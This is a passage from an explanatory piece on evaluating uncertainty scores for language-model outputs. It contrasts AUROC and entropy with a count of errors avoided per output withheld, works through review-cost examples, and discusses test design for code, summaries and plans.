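Suppose four in ten people begin their summary of the hospital merger with the cost, three with the job losses and three with waiting times. The entropy is 1.09. A model whose summaries divide in the same way has the same entropy, which is not a concern because people's summaries vary just as much. A model that always begins with the cost has an entropy of zero, which would count as a good sign under ordinary semantic entropy.

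A model's outputs can vary as much as human ones and still be bad. Ten generated summaries could split among topics in the same proportions as human summaries and all give a false figure. In dialogue, Giulianelli and colleagues found that a model's replies to a marriage proposal had about the right variety but included several incoherent ones. The measured human variety also depends on how researchers collect the responses, since one person asked for five different replies may vary them more than five people would.

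### Counting the errors avoided

AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, but a user normally applies only one. Suppose a developer has time to check two programs out of ten, four of which are bad. Two scores rank them as follows:

| | From most to least uncertain | AUROC | Bad programs among the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score C | 2 bad, 6 good, 2 bad | 0.5 | 2 |
| Score D | 3 good, 4 bad, 3 good | 0.5 | 0 |

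Both scores are no better than guessing by AUROC, but for this developer, score C is as good as possible and score D is useless. The prediction rejection ratio also averages over cutoffs, and Ielanskyi and colleagues mention reports that including rejection rates above 50 per cent distorts it. Few users would discard that many outputs anyway.

A more direct measure is the number of errors avoided per output withheld:

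errors avoided per output withheld = (bad outputs withheld) / (all outputs withheld)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are bad, and the 200 most uncertain include 120 of them. Withholding those 200 avoids 0.6 errors per program withheld, compared with an average of 0.3 for a random choice. If each review takes 20 minutes and always catches the error, and using a bad program wastes 50 minutes, reviewing the 200 takes 4,000 minutes and saves 6,000. Reviewing 200 random programs would also take 4,000 minutes but save only 3,000 on average.

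Reviewing the withheld programs breaks even when the share of bad ones among them equals the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, here 40 per cent. If only 5 per cent of all programs were bad, a score that tripled that rate among the withheld programs would raise it to 15 per cent, and the reviews would cost more than they saved. A result from one team may therefore not apply to another with different costs or a better model.

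Tests that count avoided errors can contradict the impression given by AUROC. Rakasi and colleagues found that replacing uncertain programs usually lowered the success rate, and KnowNo's kitchen robot did no better than it would have by asking for help at random. But these tests still require knowing which outputs are bad, so wrong labels remain a problem.

### Choosing tests for code, summaries and plans

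For code, the most informative evaluation of an uncertainty score would generate several programs per problem and run them on tests that people have audited. It could show whether the score identifies hard problems, whether it picks the better program for a given problem, and how many failures a given amount of reviewing would avoid. But it could not show whether the tests match what the user wanted. If the request is to "sort the names" and the tests require uppercase letters to come before lowercase ones, a program that ignores case fails even though many users would prefer it. Collecting solutions from several programmers could expose such ambiguity, but the differences among them would not show whether any one program works.

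Summaries have no equivalent of an audited test suite, but people can mark false claims and missing facts separately, so that a score can be tested against each. Using several automatic judges can reduce this work, though they may all miss the same omission. The test should compare summaries of the same document, because some documents are harder to summarise than others. Comparing summaries by different people helps most with judging emphasis, since it can show that leading with the job losses is a normal choice. Weighting errors by the harm they cause matters more for summaries than for most benchmark programs, because omitting the boil-water notice is far worse than giving the wrong day for its end.

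A formal checker can label exactly whether a plan is valid. It can also accept every valid route, which SALT's maze task does not. It can't test a predicted chance of success in the world, because one attempt shows only whether the plan worked that time. Checking a prediction of 0.8 for one plan takes repeated attempts, and even 25 leave a margin of error of about 0.16. When repetition is too expensive or dangerous, researchers have to pool attempts at many plans, and the score can then do well just by being higher for easy tasks.
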